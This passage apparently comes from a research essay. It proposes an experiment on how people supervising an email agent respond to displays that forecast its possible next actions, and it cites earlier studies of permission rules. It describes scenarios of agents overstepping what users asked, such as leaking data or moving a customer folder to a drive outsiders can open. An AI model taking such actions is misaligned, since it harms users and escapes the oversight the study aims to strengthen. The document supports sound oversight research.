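No published experiment appears to have shown people several possible next actions of a language-model agent and measured which ones they stopped, though several other projects come close. *Foresee* (2026) previews the next steps in a task and what follows from a mistake, but apparently for people who carry out the task themselves. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent that pauses and offers a choice when a blind user's preference is unclear, but the options are not forecasts of what the agent would do.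 *SafePred* (2026) predicts the later effects of an agent's actions, but for an automatic safeguard.

### An experiment that would test it directly

Such an experiment is feasible because most of its parts already exist. Researchers could adapt the simulated day from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without a software background supervised 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who reviewed every action. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went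 through. A new experiment should therefore not assume that fewer requests make people more careful.

A longer version could have each participant supervise 100 actions of an email agent, two of them harmful. At about half a minute per action, this would take just under an hour. Participants would also have paid work of their own to do, so that reading a long display takes time away from it.

Every participant would see the exact pending action, the user's rule and the log, since Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that these matter most. The display would also show no forecast, the single most likely future, or several futures grouped by their effects, with a count beside each group. It would either include or omit the agent's stated reason. Combining these options gives six displays, including a forecast without a reason, which nobody tested with uncrewed vehicles.

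The two harmful cases should differ in when the harm occurs. One should be a pending email that would leak data. The other should be a harmless-looking step that makes a later leak likely, such as moving the customer folder to a drive that outsiders can open. If the software holds each action until the participant responds, the next action is already certain, and showing several possible futures may add little to showing that action's effect. If range displays have an advantage, it should therefore appear mainly in the second case.

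The experiment needs to include some wrong forecasts. In a quarter of the harmful cases, for instance, the futures shown on the screen would leave out the harm, either because it is rare or because the simulator lacks a forwarding rule. If people who see a forecast catch fewer of these cases than people who don't, the first group is relying on it too much.

Participants could allow the action, refuse it, correct it or suspend the agent. To score their choices, the researchers would restore the mailbox and run each choice many times, along with a placebo in which the agent continues. They would keep these runs separate from those that produced the forecasts, and script the customers' replies so that every replay gets the same answers. An intervention would count as needless if it prevented no harm in the replays. The researchers would calculate all four measures of intervention quality from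 the same runs.

The number of participants depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose several futures reduce the approval of harmful actions from 32.5 to 24.2 percent, the same as the last step in Hossain and colleagues' study. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this, each kind of forecast needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 455

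decisions about harmful actions, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. At two such decisions per person, that is about 230 people for each of the three kinds of forecast, or 690 in total. Detecting the same difference among the delayed harms alone would take twice as many. Both numbers are slightly too low, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. But Anthropic's test of permission requests had 1,053 paid testers, so a study of this size is realistic.

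Showing several futures would be better than showing one if it led people to stop more harmful actions without refusing many more harmless ones. If people stopped more of both, the researchers would have to weigh the harms prevented against the extra harmless actions refused, as in the earlier worked example, and check whether a plain warning to be careful has the same effect. They should also test a simple program that blocks an action whenever a serious harm appears in the same forecasts. If the program does as well as the people, the company can use the forecasts without showing them to anyone.
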